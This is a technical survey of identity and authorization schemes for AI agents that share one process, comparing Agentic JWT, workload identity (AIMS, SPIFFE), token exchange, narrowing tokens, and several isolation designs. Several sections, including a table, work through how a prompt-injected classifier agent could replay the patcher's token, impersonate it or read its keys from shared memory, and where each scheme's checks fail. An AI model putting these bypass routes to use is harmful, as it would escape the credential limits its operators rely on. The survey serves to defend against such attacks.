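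The delegation hash replaces the plain list of names that the token carried in Goswami's earlier paper. A service can compare the hash with that of an expected chain, but it can't read the names directly. This is only an inconvenience in a small program. Four agents can form 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 chains in which no agent appears twice, so an investigator who knows the names can calculate all the hashes and find the match.

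The paper's sample token also named the repository, the branch (a separate line of work within it) and the exact version of the code the agent was working on. The draft's token has no such fields. With them, a service could have refused a manipulated patcher's write to any other repository, even though the agent, the step and the scope were all correct.

### Where the classifier's replay fails

The shim sends the patcher's write request to the code-hosting service with the token and a signature made with the patcher's private key. The service confirms that the token was signed by the authorization server, hasn't expired and is meant for this service. It checks that the agent's checksum and registration number are present, that the workflow step fits the request and that the scopes allow a write. Finally, it uses the public key in the token to check the signature on the request. All the checks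 pass, so the service accepts the patch.

Now suppose the classifier obtains the same token within five minutes, perhaps because a tool copied it into the program's shared record of messages. The classifier's general-purpose tool sends a write request with the patcher's token. The token is genuine and current, and its audience, step and scope are correct, so the request passes every check but the last, which requires a signature that matches the patcher's public key. The request has either no signature or one made with the classifier's key, so the service refuses it.

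The defense depends on a single check, which Goswami marks as optional in the list of steps for the service. The draft's security considerations recommend the check but don't require it, and the authorization server's reply even describes the token as a bearer token. A service that skips the check will accept the replay, as will one that doesn't support Agentic JWT and treats the token as an ordinary one. The scheme is easy to adopt because it is compatible with such services, but they don't provide this protection.

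The classifier has other options besides replaying the token:

| What the classifier tries | What should stop it | When this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting a token for the patching step under its own name | The rule that only the patcher may perform the step | Workflow checks are off |
| Requesting a token as the patcher, with the classifier's checksum | The comparison of checksums | The classifier supplies the patcher's checksum instead |
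| Requesting a token as the patcher, with the patcher's checksum | The need for the patcher's private key to use the token | The service skips the signature check |
| Requesting `repo:write` for its own step | A limit on the classifier's scopes, or a service that notices that the step doesn't involve writing | Neither server makes such a check |

The patcher's checksum is not secret, since every token the patcher receives contains it. The bridge identifier should prevent the two attempts to pose as the patcher, because the shim, not the agent, sets the name in the request. But Goswami's draft leaves the bridge identifier out of its list of safeguards, which has ten entries although the draft says there are twelve. All of these defenses also depend on the classifier being unable to use the patcher's private key, which may be in memory that both agents share.

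The draft opens with a classifier that tricks the patcher into modifying critical files, and the protocol only partly prevents this. If the classifier's text prompts the patcher to act outside the registered workflow, or before anyone has approved the plan, the authorization server can refuse the token. If the text influences the plan and the patcher carries it out at the proper step, the identifier, checksum, key and scope are all correct, so the protocol cannot detect the problem, though a person might notice it at the approval step. Goswami excludes the safety of the language model from the draft's scope but lists prompt injection among the threats the draft addresses.

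### Tests and overhead

Goswami built a version of the patching program to test the protocol. The program watches a code repository for changes, identifies the packages the code depends on, looks up their known vulnerabilities in a public database, and then plans, applies and merges the patches. GitHub does not support Agentic JWT, so a proxy in front of it performed the checks GitHub would otherwise make.

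Goswami planned to reproduce twelve threats, including token replay, changes to an agent's prompt and skipped approval steps, first with ordinary OAuth tokens and then with intent tokens. Goswami says the prototype blocked 100% of the threat requests but doesn't give the number of requests, the models or the result for each threat. The paper leaves the full results to a later journal article. The draft refers readers to the paper for the experimental validation.

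The speed figures are also hard to interpret. The paper's abstract gives an overhead of less than a millisecond, and its list of contributions gives less than 2 milliseconds for detecting impersonation within the process. According to Goswami's draft, issuing an intent token takes about 4.3% longer than issuing a standard OAuth token, but the draft does not explain how he measured this. If that 4.3% is less than a millisecond, a standard token takes less than about 23 milliseconds to issue (1 ÷ 0.043 ≈ 23).

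The number of tokens probably matters more than the extra time each one takes. In the five-step workflow, four steps belong to agents, so the program needs at least four intent tokens where it might have used one ordinary token. If an ordinary token takes 20 milliseconds, four intent tokens take 4 × 20 × 1.043 ≈ 83 milliseconds. A call to a language model can take seconds, so this delay is unlikely to be a strong objection to the scheme.

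The missing security results are a bigger problem. Goswami doesn't report how often the system refused legitimate requests. This matters because the prompt check has to distinguish ordinary changes from malicious ones. An agent's prompt usually has blanks that the program fills with user input or tool results, and injected text can arrive the same way. Goswami acknowledges that ordinary and malicious changes are hard to tell apart and that his method still needs testing in varied real situations. He also gives no results for an attacker who can run code in the process and use another agent's key.

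His published work shows how a service could distinguish agents in one program, and the signature check is logically sound if each key stays with its agent. The work does not yet show how well the prototype performs.

### The status of the draft

The first version of the Internet-Draft is dated December 31, 2025, and the second is dated June 27, 2026. The second appears to change only the version number and dates. Goswami left the security considerations as they were, so the signature check is still optional, the workflow checks are still off by default, and the sample code still conflicts with the checksum rules.

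The draft is an individual submission. In the record for the first version, Goswami is the sole author, and no group within the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, had adopted it. Its intended status is "informational", so it would not become a standard even if the IETF published it. The June version is due to expire in late December 2026 because Internet-Drafts last at most six months.

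Adoption would require changes to the agent program, the authorization server and the outside service. Goswami names coordinating these changes as a barrier. He has also applied for a US patent on the system, which companies would have to consider before building it into their products.

### Support from government agencies

The idea that each agent should have its own identity has much wider support than this protocol does. The project NIST proposed in February 2026 starts from the premise that organizations should treat agents as identifiable entities, not anonymous automation under shared credentials, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST asked what information should define an agent's identity, and whether that identity should be permanent or tied to a task. Agentic JWT combines permanent and task-bound identity.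 The patcher's name is permanent, its checksum lasts until its configuration changes, and its token covers one step and expires after five minutes.

In its August 27 post, NIST warned that sharing credentials "between humans or agents" makes it hard to hold anyone accountable, especially in finance and health care, where organizations may have to prove who did what. A classifier and a patcher that use the same token are sharing credentials in this sense, and the warning is the post's best support for giving agents within a program separate identities.

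Several of the post's other recommendations match features of Agentic JWT. Besides DPoP, NIST recommends tokens that work only for a particular service and short-lived credentials for short-lived agents. It also mentions Transaction Tokens, a proposed way of passing authorization details along a chain of calls so that permissions can narrow with each delegation.

But the post doesn't discuss agents that share a process. It recommends that companies use OAuth, which can identify a whole application, and SPIFFE, which usually identifies a running workload. A company could follow this advice and still have one identity for all four agents in the patching program.

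NIST published its ten tenets on October 27. Booth, Fisher and Galluzzo wrote them with Tom Clancy of MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, and drew on more than 600 responses to the February paper. Besides a distinct identity for every agent, Biometric Update's summary includes these requirements:

- An investigator can trace the agent to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
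- People take part in decisions when the stakes are high.
- What an agent may do is separate from what it decides to try.
- A record of its actions reveals any tampering, and the agent cannot alter it.

Agentic JWT satisfies some of these more easily than others. Its tokens are temporary, and the authorization server, which runs outside the agents' program, uses fixed rules to decide whether to issue them. It provides minimal access only if the server also limits each agent's scopes. The server can keep a log of issued tokens where the agents can't reach it, but the shim's record of the workflow is harder to protect because it is in the same process as the agents.

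NIST does not treat identity as sufficient. Biometric Update reports that, to stop a confused deputy, NIST calls for combining controlled delegation, least privilege, policy separate from the agent, and access decisions that follow fixed rules. Organizations are to apply the tenets according to the risk of what their agents do. The article does not mention agents that share a process. NIST plans to follow the tenets with a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products, and those examples would have to assign identities to specific pieces of software.

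*What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post from the access-control company Permit.io, describes related concerns in an advisory from the US National Security Agency (NSA): hidden chains of delegation, agents that create sub-agents, and scattered logs that obscure what caused an action. The post's example resembles the invoice case, where the outside service receives the last agent's credential but not the user's original limits. This supports keeping a record of delegation, as Agentic JWT does, but the same reasoning applies equally to agents on different machines.

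Agents that create other agents are especially difficult for Agentic JWT to support. An agent has to register before it can request a token, and registration requires an administrator's authority. Goswami says agentic programs can create sub-agents while they run, but a sub-agent with a newly written prompt would have no checksum on file. The developer would have to either let the program register agents automatically, which weakens the administrator's control, or have new sub-agents use an existing agent's identity, which brings back the shared credential.

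## The case for giving the identity to the workload

Kasselman, Lombardo and four other engineers, from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, start from a simpler idea than Goswami's: an AI agent is software, and companies already have ways to identify running software. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026) defines an agent as a workload that repeatedly interacts with a language model and a set of tools until the model or the program's own logic ends the task. Without proposing a new protocol, it explains how to combine OAuth with workload identity, the approach SP 800-207A recommended for microservices, and calls the result an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS).

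*Assembly Required*, an IDPro article for identity professionals by one of the six, explains the reasoning. Every new proposal for agent identity seemed to reinvent token formats and credential lifecycles that already worked at enormous scale. The article describes the industry as having an "assembly gap" rather than a "standards gap".

The Internet-Draft by Kasselman and colleagues has gone further at the IETF than Agentic JWT. Its third revision, dated July 6, 2026, is the latest under its original name. By September 9 the Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group had adopted it as `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved it as a standard.

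### How a workload gets its identity

Under AIMS, every agent must have exactly one WIMSE identifier, a name in the form of a web address that is unique within an organization's trust domain (the systems that rely on the same identity authority). The most established kind is the SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) ID. The patching program's ID might be `spiffe://example.com/patching-program`.

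SPIRE is the main open-source implementation of SPIFFE. It has a central server, which acts as the identity authority, and a small helper program on each machine. A typical setup works like this:

1. An administrator writes a rule on the server, for instance that any program running from a certain container image under a certain service account is the patching program.
2. The helper proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
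3. The patching program starts and contacts the helper through a local connection. It presents no password or key.
4. The helper asks the kernel which process is at the other end of the connection, and asks the container platform which image and service account that process belongs to.
5. If the answers match the rule, the helper generates a key pair, and the server signs a certificate that contains the SPIFFE ID and the public key. By default the certificate lasts an hour.
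6. The helper gives the certificate and private key to the program and replaces them before they expire.
7. When the program connects to another service, it presents the certificate and proves that it holds the private key. The other service does the same, an arrangement called mutual TLS.

The fourth step is attestation, which uses evidence from the kernel and the container platform, so a program can't get the patching program's identity just by giving its name. In Agentic JWT, by contrast, the authorization server compares a checksum that the agents' own process reports.

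Kasselman and colleagues use the broader term "posture assessment" and leave the choice of evidence to each organization. The evidence can be a hardware measurement, the origin of the software, or an operator's assertion. Two companies could therefore both follow AIMS and have very different grounds for trusting their agents' identities.

Certificates are awkward when a proxy or gateway sits between the two services, because the encrypted connection ends there and a new one begins. WIMSE is therefore developing a signed token that names the workload and its public key. With each request, the workload sends this token and a second, short-lived token signed with the matching private key. The second token applies only to that request, much like the signed statement in DPoP.

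The program can then log in to an OAuth authorization server with its workload credential instead of a stored password. In the access token it receives, the `client_id` field names the agent and the `sub` (subject) field names the user the agent is acting for. Outside services that accept OAuth tokens can handle this one as usual.

AIMS also forbids giving the language model access to any credentials. Yaron Sheffer, a member of the working group, asked for this rule in June because the model is the part of an agent most exposed to prompt injection. *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth* (Bu, 2026), which quotes Sheffer's review, suggests putting the credentials behind a separate component that receives limited requests from the model and can refuse them. The July version includes Sheffer's rule but doesn't require Bu's component.

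### Several agents in one workload

Kasselman and colleagues do not discuss several agents sharing one workload, and they never mention sub-agents. In their model, when one agent uses another, the second is a separate service. The first calls it over a network, as it would call any tool, and presents an access token.

The AIMS definitions limit how a developer can describe the patching program. The whole program counts as an agent because it is a workload that repeatedly interacts with a model and tools. Described this way, it has one identifier, and the supervisor, planner, classifier and patcher are its internal parts. Each of the four also interacts repeatedly with a model, so a developer might prefer to count them as four agents. But AIMS doesn't allow an agent to be smaller than a workload, so each would have to be a workload with its own identifier and credentials.

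WIMSE's architecture draft, which the IETF's list of WIMSE drafts summarizes, defines a workload as software that runs for a specific purpose, possibly as several instances. A hundred copies of the patching program can therefore be one workload. The definition allows a workload to be larger than a process, but it gives no way to identify anything smaller than a process.

SPIRE has the same limit. An administrator can write four rules that match the same process, one for each agent, and SPIRE will issue four identities. But the kernel identifies only the process making the request, not the function inside it, so the helper gives all four identities to any code in the process that requests them.

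Members of the working group have questioned the definition. According to the IETF's minutes of a July 2026 meeting, one participant asked to separate "agent" from "workload", and another opposed adoption at that stage because the draft conflated the two. A third doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether something with only a client identifier and a secret would count as one. Most of the recorded speakers supported the work.

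### Recording delegation in a token

When the agents are separate workloads, an existing standard can record which of them acted for whom. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in 2020, lets a client trade one token for another. The request can include a subject token for the person on whose behalf the work is done and an actor token for the party doing it. The new token can then name the user in `sub` and the acting party in `act`. In what RFC 8693 calls impersonation, the new token has no `act` field, and the service that receives it may be unable to tell that anyone other than the user is involved.

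Suppose a developer named Alice starts the patching program, and the supervisor and the patcher are separate workloads. Her consent also covers sending email, which the agent that notifies her team needs to do. The supervisor exchanges its token for one it can present to the patcher, and the patcher exchanges that for one it can present to the code-hosting service.

| Claim | After Alice consents | Supervisor to patcher | Patcher to code-hosting service |
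|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` (user) | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| `client_id` (client that requested the token) | Supervisor | Supervisor | Patcher |
| `aud` (intended recipient) | Code-hosting service | Patcher | Code-hosting service |
| `scope` (permissions) | `repo:read`, `repo:write`, `vulnerability:read`, `email:send` | `repo:read`, `repo:write`, `vulnerability:read` | `repo:write` |
| `act` (acting party) | None | Supervisor | Patcher, acting for the supervisor |

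In the last token, the `act` field contains another `act` field:

```
"sub": "alice",
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://example.com/patcher",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.com/supervisor"
  }
}
```

The outermost entry is the current actor, and each entry inside it is an earlier one. This token shows an investigator that the patcher made the request, that the supervisor passed the work to the patcher, and that both were acting for Alice. RFC 8693 treats earlier actors as information only, so a service may base its decision on Alice and the patcher, but not on the supervisor.

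The standard also doesn't guarantee that permissions shrink. The supervisor asked for three scopes instead of four, and the patcher for one instead of three, but the authorization server's policy determines what each gets.

If all the agents run in one workload, the token under AIMS has Alice as its subject and the patching program as its client, with no delegation chain. The program could still exchange tokens with itself, but the `act` field would then show the program acting for itself.

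AIMS recommends token exchange for several purposes without mentioning the `act` field. In June, before the group adopted the draft, a participant had asked its authors to make sure it covered chains of agents, according to the minutes in IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026). The July version's section on agents that call other agents is two sentences long. Sweeney (2026) argues in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* that existing standards do not narrow authority when one agent delegates to another, and proposes a protocol that would do so as a companion to AIMS, which leaves the details of delegation to OAuth.

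### Transaction tokens

An access token usually covers more than one request. Suppose the code-hosting service consists of several smaller services that pass the patcher's token among themselves. Anyone who finds the token in one of their logs could use it to change a different file, unless it requires proof of possession.

A transaction token limits the damage. The first of the smaller services exchanges the patcher's access token for a token that covers only this transaction, for example one change to one file in one repository. It has a unique transaction number and can include the user's identity and details of the original request. It expires quickly, and nobody can use it as an access token or for a transaction with different details. The services behind the first one can therefore check both who is calling them and what the patcher originally asked for.

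Transaction tokens mostly work within one trust domain, although some proposals would extend them. AIMS would let a service exchange a transaction token for a new access token when it has to call a service outside the domain. Sheffer objected in June that transaction tokens have no standard field for scopes, so it is unclear how the exchange would preserve the original limits. The July version of AIMS still includes the exchange and doesn't address the objection.

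In the invoice case, a transaction token carrying the read-only restriction would have let the finance agent's tool refuse the payment, but only if the developer had defined a field for the restriction and the tool checked that field.

### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server for every delegation. Another kind of token lets the holder add restrictions without calling the server, and prevents later holders from removing them. Google researchers published a well-known version, called macaroons, in 2014. Macaroons use HMAC, a hash that only someone with a secret key can calculate.

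Suppose the code-hosting service has a secret key K and issues a token to the supervisor. The supervisor adds one restriction before passing the token to the patcher, and the patcher adds another before giving it to a tool:

s₀ = HMAC(K, original token)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only the repository web-shop")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "only the file requirements.txt")

The tool receives the original token, both restrictions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. When the tool makes a request, the service repeats the calculation from K. If the result is s₂, nobody has altered the restrictions, and the service checks the request against each of them. To remove the last restriction, the tool would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. Similar designs use public-key signatures, so services can check a token without the issuer's secret.

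The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), an individual Internet-Draft, includes rules for narrowing authority when one agent delegates to another. Karthik Rampalli's competing draft, *PEDIGREE* (2026), points out that AIP leaves limits on total use to the platform that runs the agents. If an orchestrator may spend $100 and gives each of three sub-agents a token with a $100 limit, each token stays within the original limit, but together the sub-agents can spend $300. Something has to keep a running total, and Rampalli worries that a compromised orchestrator could defeat that check if there is no other.

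A developer could narrow tokens inside one workload, because narrowing does not require the sub-agents to have separate identities. This would limit what each agent's tools can do with the tokens they receive, but code that can read the supervisor's original token from the shared memory could still use it.

### Reasons to stop at the workload

The best reason to give the identity to the workload is that something outside the workload can verify it. The kernel can identify the process that opened a connection, and the container platform can identify the image it started, but neither can determine whether the classifier or the patcher inside that process led to a request. A token that names only the patching program is less informative than one that names the patcher, but the issuer has independent evidence of the program's identity.

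A second reason is that companies can start with tools they already have, such as SPIFFE, which many run for their other services. During the June meeting, two of the draft's authors shared links to documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Snowflake on workload identity federation, which lets a program use an identity from its own platform to access another company's service. A company that adopts AIMS can therefore remove long-lived API keys from its agents. AIMS calls these keys an "antipattern" because they are hard to replace and don't show who is using them. Short-lived credentials tied to a key would make token thefts like the one in the Drift case much less useful to attackers. This benefit doesn't depend on distinguishing the agents inside a program.

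Third, the outside service needs few changes or none, whereas Agentic JWT gives its full protection only if that service installs new software.

The claim that existing standards suffice is somewhat overstated, though. OAuth, token exchange and mutual TLS are finished standards, and SPIFFE is widely used, but the IETF's page for the WIMSE group still listed seven active drafts in June 2026, including those for identifiers, credentials and signed requests. Transaction tokens were also still a draft. Sheffer, who supported AIMS, complained that it never explains when a workload identity is enough by itself and when an agent also needs OAuth. He proposed using workload identity alone for calls within one domain that involve no delegation, and adding OAuth when a service has to know whom an agent is acting for.

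Sheffer also thought workload identity was a much poorer fit for agents that a company buys or rents. The company may be unable to attest such an agent or control when its identity begins and ends. Sweeney raises a related problem with short-lived agents. They can't register themselves as OAuth clients when they start, and SPIFFE requires an administrator to set up identities. A single SPIFFE rule can cover any number of copies of a program, so this is less work than registering every agent. But if the supervisor creates a sub-agent with a new prompt inside the same process, the rule gives the sub-agent the program's existing identity.

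### The objection that sub-agents look alike

Rampalli gives the example of an orchestrator that creates one sub-agent to book flights and another to file expenses. Both use the orchestrator's credentials, so after an incident those credentials don't show which one acted. AIMS requires logs to record the agent's identifier, the user, the resource, the action and the decision, but with one identifier for the whole program these entries would be the same for either sub-agent. AIMS also recommends that operators be able to reconstruct a task "across service boundaries", but a function call from the supervisor to the patcher doesn't cross one.

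When Rampalli presented this problem to the working group in July, AIMS co-authors Jeff Lombardo and Aaron Parecki responded. According to the IETF's brief notes, Lombardo asked how agents could share a credential that requires proof of possession, and Parecki said OAuth measures could prevent the sharing. These are good answers when the sub-agents run in separate processes, since the orchestrator can keep its private key in its own memory, but they are weak when the agents run in one process and share the memory that holds the key.

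AIMS offers a better reply when it advises requesting only the minimum scopes for each task. One workload can hold several access tokens, so the patching program could request a token with only `vulnerability:read` for the classifier's tools and another with `repo:write` for the patcher's. If an injected instruction then led the classifier to attempt a write through its own tool, the code-hosting service would refuse, just as it would if the classifier had its own identity. The earlier count of agent-permission pairs would fall from 12 to the necessary 5. The log would still name only the patching program, and the protection would depend on the program attaching the right token to each request, but this approach removes much of the excess authority without any new identities.

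The platform that runs the agents could also vouch for each of them, as Carleton (2026) proposes in *Workload Authorization Grant*. The draft is a variant of AIMS for platforms that host many agents for each customer. Carleton works at Anthropic but presents the draft as exploratory and not as the company's position. Carleton observes that the person who creates an agent usually isn't allowed to set up credentials for it at outside services, so in practice all of a customer's agents share one credential, and the service can't attribute an action to a particular agent.

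Under this proposal, the customer's administrator configures the outside service's authorization server once to trust the platform. The platform then signs a statement for each agent that needs access. In Carleton's example, the statement is valid for five minutes and contains a permanent identifier for the agent, its display name ("Support Triage Agent"), its groups and roles, and the channel it works in. The authorization server must accept any agent the platform has signed for, even one it has no record of, and the service decides what an agent with those groups and roles may do. A new agent needs no registration there, which would avoid the difficulty Agentic JWT has with sub-agents created during a task.

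Most of the draft's sections are still placeholders. It covers agents acting on their own behalf and leaves requests made on a user's behalf to later documents, which might name the agent in the `act` field. Anyone who presents the signed statement can use it, because Carleton has not yet chosen a form of proof of possession.

Carleton still defines an agent as a hosted workload, so the proposal doesn't directly cover the four agents in the patching program. A developer could adapt it by having the agent framework act as the platform and sign for each sub-agent. But any code in the shared process might be able to use the framework's signing key, and a separate signing service would have to rely on the process to identify which agent made a request. The developer would have to run the patcher and the classifier as separate workloads for the runtime to attest their identities separately.

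## The case for running each agent in its own isolated environment

Supporters of isolation argue that agents that need different levels of trust should not share a process. Inside one process, a rule about which agent may use which credential holds only while all the code there follows it. If the patcher and the classifier run in separate environments, the operating system keeps each one out of the other's memory, and a service outside both can verify which of them is calling.

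In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found this weakness even in software meant to manage agents. AIOS, a research system that schedules agents' requests to language models, offers its services through an interface modeled on a kernel's, but the agents it hosts share its memory and can bypass that interface. SmythOS's open-source runtime checks permissions inside the application's own process, where other code can skip the check. These findings come from reading code and documentation, not from attacks.

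This view sometimes allows agents to share an environment. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* recommends grouping agents into public, internal and privileged zones on separate networks, and also checking the caller's identity. It warns against treating all internal agents as trusted. In the patching program, the classifier reads text from outsiders and the patcher can change code, so those two should run in separate environments. The supervisor and planner could perhaps share a third.

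### What each kind of isolation leaves in common

The weakest option is to run each agent in a separate process and have the agents pass messages through a connection that the kernel manages. They still share the kernel, the network and the file system, and usually a user account, so one coding assistant can rewrite another's settings. A sandbox limits this sharing by having the kernel block access to certain files, connections or system calls. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox in Codex, its coding agent, turns off network access for commands, and any network rules the user sets also apply to programs those commands start.

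A container isolates an agent further, because Linux gives the processes inside it their own view of the file system, the list of running programs and the network, and can limit their memory and processor time. But every container on a machine uses the same kernel, so an attacker who exploits a kernel bug from the classifier's container may reach the patcher's. The two containers also share any folder that an administrator attaches to both.

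A lightweight virtual machine has its own kernel. The processor keeps its memory separate from other virtual machines, and the software that manages the machines gives it only a few simulated devices, which leaves an attacker less to exploit. AWS built Firecracker, the best-known example, to start in about an eighth of a second and add less than 5 megabytes of overhead per machine. Agents in separate virtual machines still share the physical hardware, the managing software and its administrator.

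A hardware enclave also protects an agent from the machine's administrator. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that the host's operating system can't read it. It also signs a measurement of the loaded code, which outsiders can check. An enclave can cover part of a program or a whole virtual machine. Agents in different enclaves on one machine still share the processor, and attackers have sometimes inferred secrets from its timing or power use.

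Enclaves are the strongest of the four only at protecting their contents from the rest of the system. The other three mainly protect the rest of the system from the agent. An enclave does not limit what a manipulated agent sends out, and two agents inside the same enclave can read each other's memory, as they could in an ordinary process.

### The precedent of web browsers

The Chrome browser faced a similar choice. It already used several processes, but pages from different websites could share one, and Chrome relied on its own code to keep them apart. In early 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a processor flaw that could let a malicious page infer data from elsewhere in its process. Google responded with Site Isolation, which gave each site its own process for nearly all desktop users and, by Google's figures, increased memory use by 10% to 13%. On Android phones, which have less memory,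 Chrome at first isolated only sites where people log in with a password.

Site Isolation is a good precedent for isolating the riskiest agents first. It is weaker evidence of how much isolation would achieve for agents, because agents in a team constantly give each other instructions, which websites seldom need to do. Site Isolation also doesn't stop a page from tricking someone into typing a password.

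### How Agyn separates agents and their tools

Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*, describe an open-source platform that applies container isolation to agents and to their tools. It runs on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers across many machines. Administrators define each agent's instructions, model, tools and secrets in configuration files, which colleagues can review like code. An agent then starts as follows:

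1. A message arrives in a thread, which is a conversation between an agent and a person or another agent.
2. A control service determines which agent the thread needs, looks up that agent's secrets and requests a new network identity for it.
3. Kubernetes starts a pod, a group of containers that share a network address. One container runs the agent, and each MCP server has a container of its own.
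4. The pod attaches the agent's saved files, so the agent can resume earlier work.
5. The agent reports every 10 seconds that it is active. After five idle minutes, by default, the platform stops the pod and deletes the identity but keeps the files and the thread.

The identity is an X.509 certificate, the same kind that websites use. The agent's pod presents the certificate whenever it connects to one of the platform's services, so the connection identifies the agent before any of the service's code runs. A gateway passes the identity to the services behind it. Access policies list the services each agent may reach, and the network blocks all other connections.

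Secrets go only into the container that needs them, normally the one with the tool server, and never into the one that runs the agent's loop. The container boundary enforces the AIMS rule that the model must not have access to credentials, so the rule doesn't depend on the program keeping secrets out of the prompt.

### The patcher and the classifier in Agyn

Suppose the developer defines the four agents separately. When the supervisor opens a thread with the classifier, Agyn starts a pod with one container for the classifier and another for a tool that looks up vulnerability reports. Only the second container has a token, which covers only `vulnerability:read`. The patcher's pod has a repository tool whose token allows writing.

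An injected write through the classifier's own tool fails, as it would with any read-only token. An attacker who runs code in the classifier's container finds neither the patcher's token nor the classifier's own in memory. The attacker can still send requests to the lookup tool, but to steal the patcher's token they would have to break out of the container or attack the patcher's tool server some other way.

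The code-hosting service doesn't receive the X.509 certificate, because the certificate is for services on Agyn's network. Someone reading the service's log can tell the two agents apart only if the developer gives their tools different accounts or tokens.

All of this depends on the developer splitting up the program. Agyn accepts any container, so a developer could install the existing LangGraph program unchanged. The platform would then treat it as one agent with one certificate, and the four agents inside would share memory as before.

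The containers within each pod are also not fully isolated from one another, because they share the pod's internal network connection. Benkovich and Valkov write that a compromised tool server has no view of the agent or the other tools, which is true of files and processes. The server could still send requests to the other tools in the pod unless they check who is calling, and the paper describes no such check. A separate proxy container connects the pod to Agyn's network, so the compromised server could probably use the agent's network identity as well. The damage would stay within one agent's permissions, which for the patcher include writing to the repository.

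Pods on the same machine normally share its kernel. An administrator can configure stronger isolation, but an agent's definition doesn't include that setting, so a reviewer can't tell from the definition how well the agent is isolated.

Benkovich and Valkov, who work for the company that develops Agyn, conclude that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or reach unauthorized services. The design supports this only if the container boundary holds and no tool ever returns its own secret in a response. They report no attack tests. Their evaluation is a table of seven features, and Agyn is the only one of the five platforms that has them all. They also report no memory use or start-up times. Start-up time matters because a message to an idle agent has to wait for a new pod.

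### Keeping keys out of the agent's process

Developers can also isolate only an agent's keys instead of the whole agent. In Zou and colleagues' design, a separate component called the Agent Kernel generates each agent's private key and never releases it. The agent receives a handle for requesting signatures. The key may be in a file, the operating system's key store or a hardware enclave. A central registry signs a credential that ties the public key to the agent's developer, code, operator and place of deployment.

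Creating a sub-agent also requires a request to the Agent Kernel, which checks that the new agent's permissions fall within its parent's:

permissions of the child ⊆ permissions of the parent

It also limits how long a chain of delegation can be, and no child's credential outlasts its parent's. Revoking the parent's credential revokes those of all its descendants.

The subset rule prevents a sub-agent from gaining authority, but it can require an orchestrator to have permissions that its own work doesn't need. The patching program's supervisor needs no permissions for its own work, but if it creates the other three agents, it must have every permission that any of them needs. The supervisor then has three permissions, the planner one, the classifier one and the patcher three, for a total of eight agent-permission pairs. That is fewer than the twelve under a shared credential but more than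 the five the work requires. The supervisor's extra permissions do little harm if none of its tools can use them, because Zou and colleagues also limit each tool call to what the tool itself declares.

The design depends on the agent having no other route to models, tools or storage, and Zou and colleagues leave it to the deployer to ensure this. They also say the Agent Kernel could be a library embedded in the application. If it ran in the agent's process, code there might read the key or bypass the checks, a weakness they criticize in other systems. The separation is sound only when the Agent Kernel runs where the agent's code cannot reach it. Zou and colleagues argue informally that the architecture is secure and leave formal proofs to later work.

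### Brokers that use a secret for the agent

A signing key is of little use with a service that accepts only an ordinary API token. For such services a broker can keep the token and make the request itself. The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP), which Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose, adds a person's approval of the exact request. If the patcher needs to change a file, the protocol works like this:

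1. The patcher's tool makes its usual request, with a reference where the token would normally go. The reference has no value to a thief.
2. The broker, or "custodian", receives a precise description of the request, including the credential, the method, the target and a hash of the content. It adds a random number that works only once.
3. The developer's own device displays the description. If the developer approves, a passkey (a login key that stays on the device) signs a hash of the description and the random number. The same step produces a key that unlocks the custodian's stored secrets.
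4. The custodian recalculates the hash and checks the signature.
5. It decrypts the token, sends the request to the code-hosting service and returns only the result.

The signed value is

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

where H is a hash function, o is the description of the request, r is the random number, and ‖ means joining the parts together. If anyone changes the file name after the developer approves, H(o) changes and the signature no longer matches. Someone who copies the custodian's stored data can't decrypt it without the passkey.

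In a test over 100 requests on one machine, a request through the custodian took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 milliseconds for sending the token directly. Yu and colleagues used software in place of a real passkey device and didn't count the time a person takes to read and approve a request, which would be far longer than the protocol's delay. A developer can avoid approving every request by giving a standing grant for low-risk actions. The recurring part of a request then takes about half a millisecond, but nobody reviews each request.

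Yu and colleagues require the custodian to run outside every component that the model's output can steer, including the tool code and the agent's memory. If the custodian ran in the same process as the agents, the agents could reach the token. By the same standard, Yu and colleagues conclude that Agentic JWT fails to keep reusable authority away from a compromised agent. Even under SUDP, the token is briefly in the custodian's memory during each request, and only a hardware enclave would protect it from an attacker who can read that memory.

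### Keys in secure hardware

Malware that searches a developer's computer for tokens is a practical reason to move keys into hardware. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of the software package Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. Ganesan proposes a background program that creates a separate key for each agent and service in the computer's security chip. The keys can't leave the chip, so there would be no keys on disk to steal.

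The software that launches the agent reads the service's address from the live connection, and the authenticator includes it in each signature. A model tricked into contacting an attacker's website therefore can't get a signature that works elsewhere. A person also signs a mandate with a passkey. It lists the services and actions the agent may use, its expiry date and the actions that need fresh approval. Services learn how well the key is protected through four levels:

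| Level | Where the key is |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary software |
| 1 | The operating system's key store, without separate hardware |
| 2 | A security chip, with the agent's code outside it |
| 3 | An enclave that also isolates the agent's code |

A package registry could require level 2 and a person's approval before it accepts a new release.

The authenticator is supposed to sign only for processes that it launched. Ganesan concedes that most desktop operating systems can't attest which process requested a signature, so the authenticator has to rely on a software check. Like SPIRE's check, even a perfect version of this one could not distinguish agents that share a process. Ganesan suggests studying lightweight virtual machines with their own attestation as a stronger form of separation.

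Nobody has built the full design. Ganesan estimates from incident reports that it would have blocked three of five known incidents and contained the other two.

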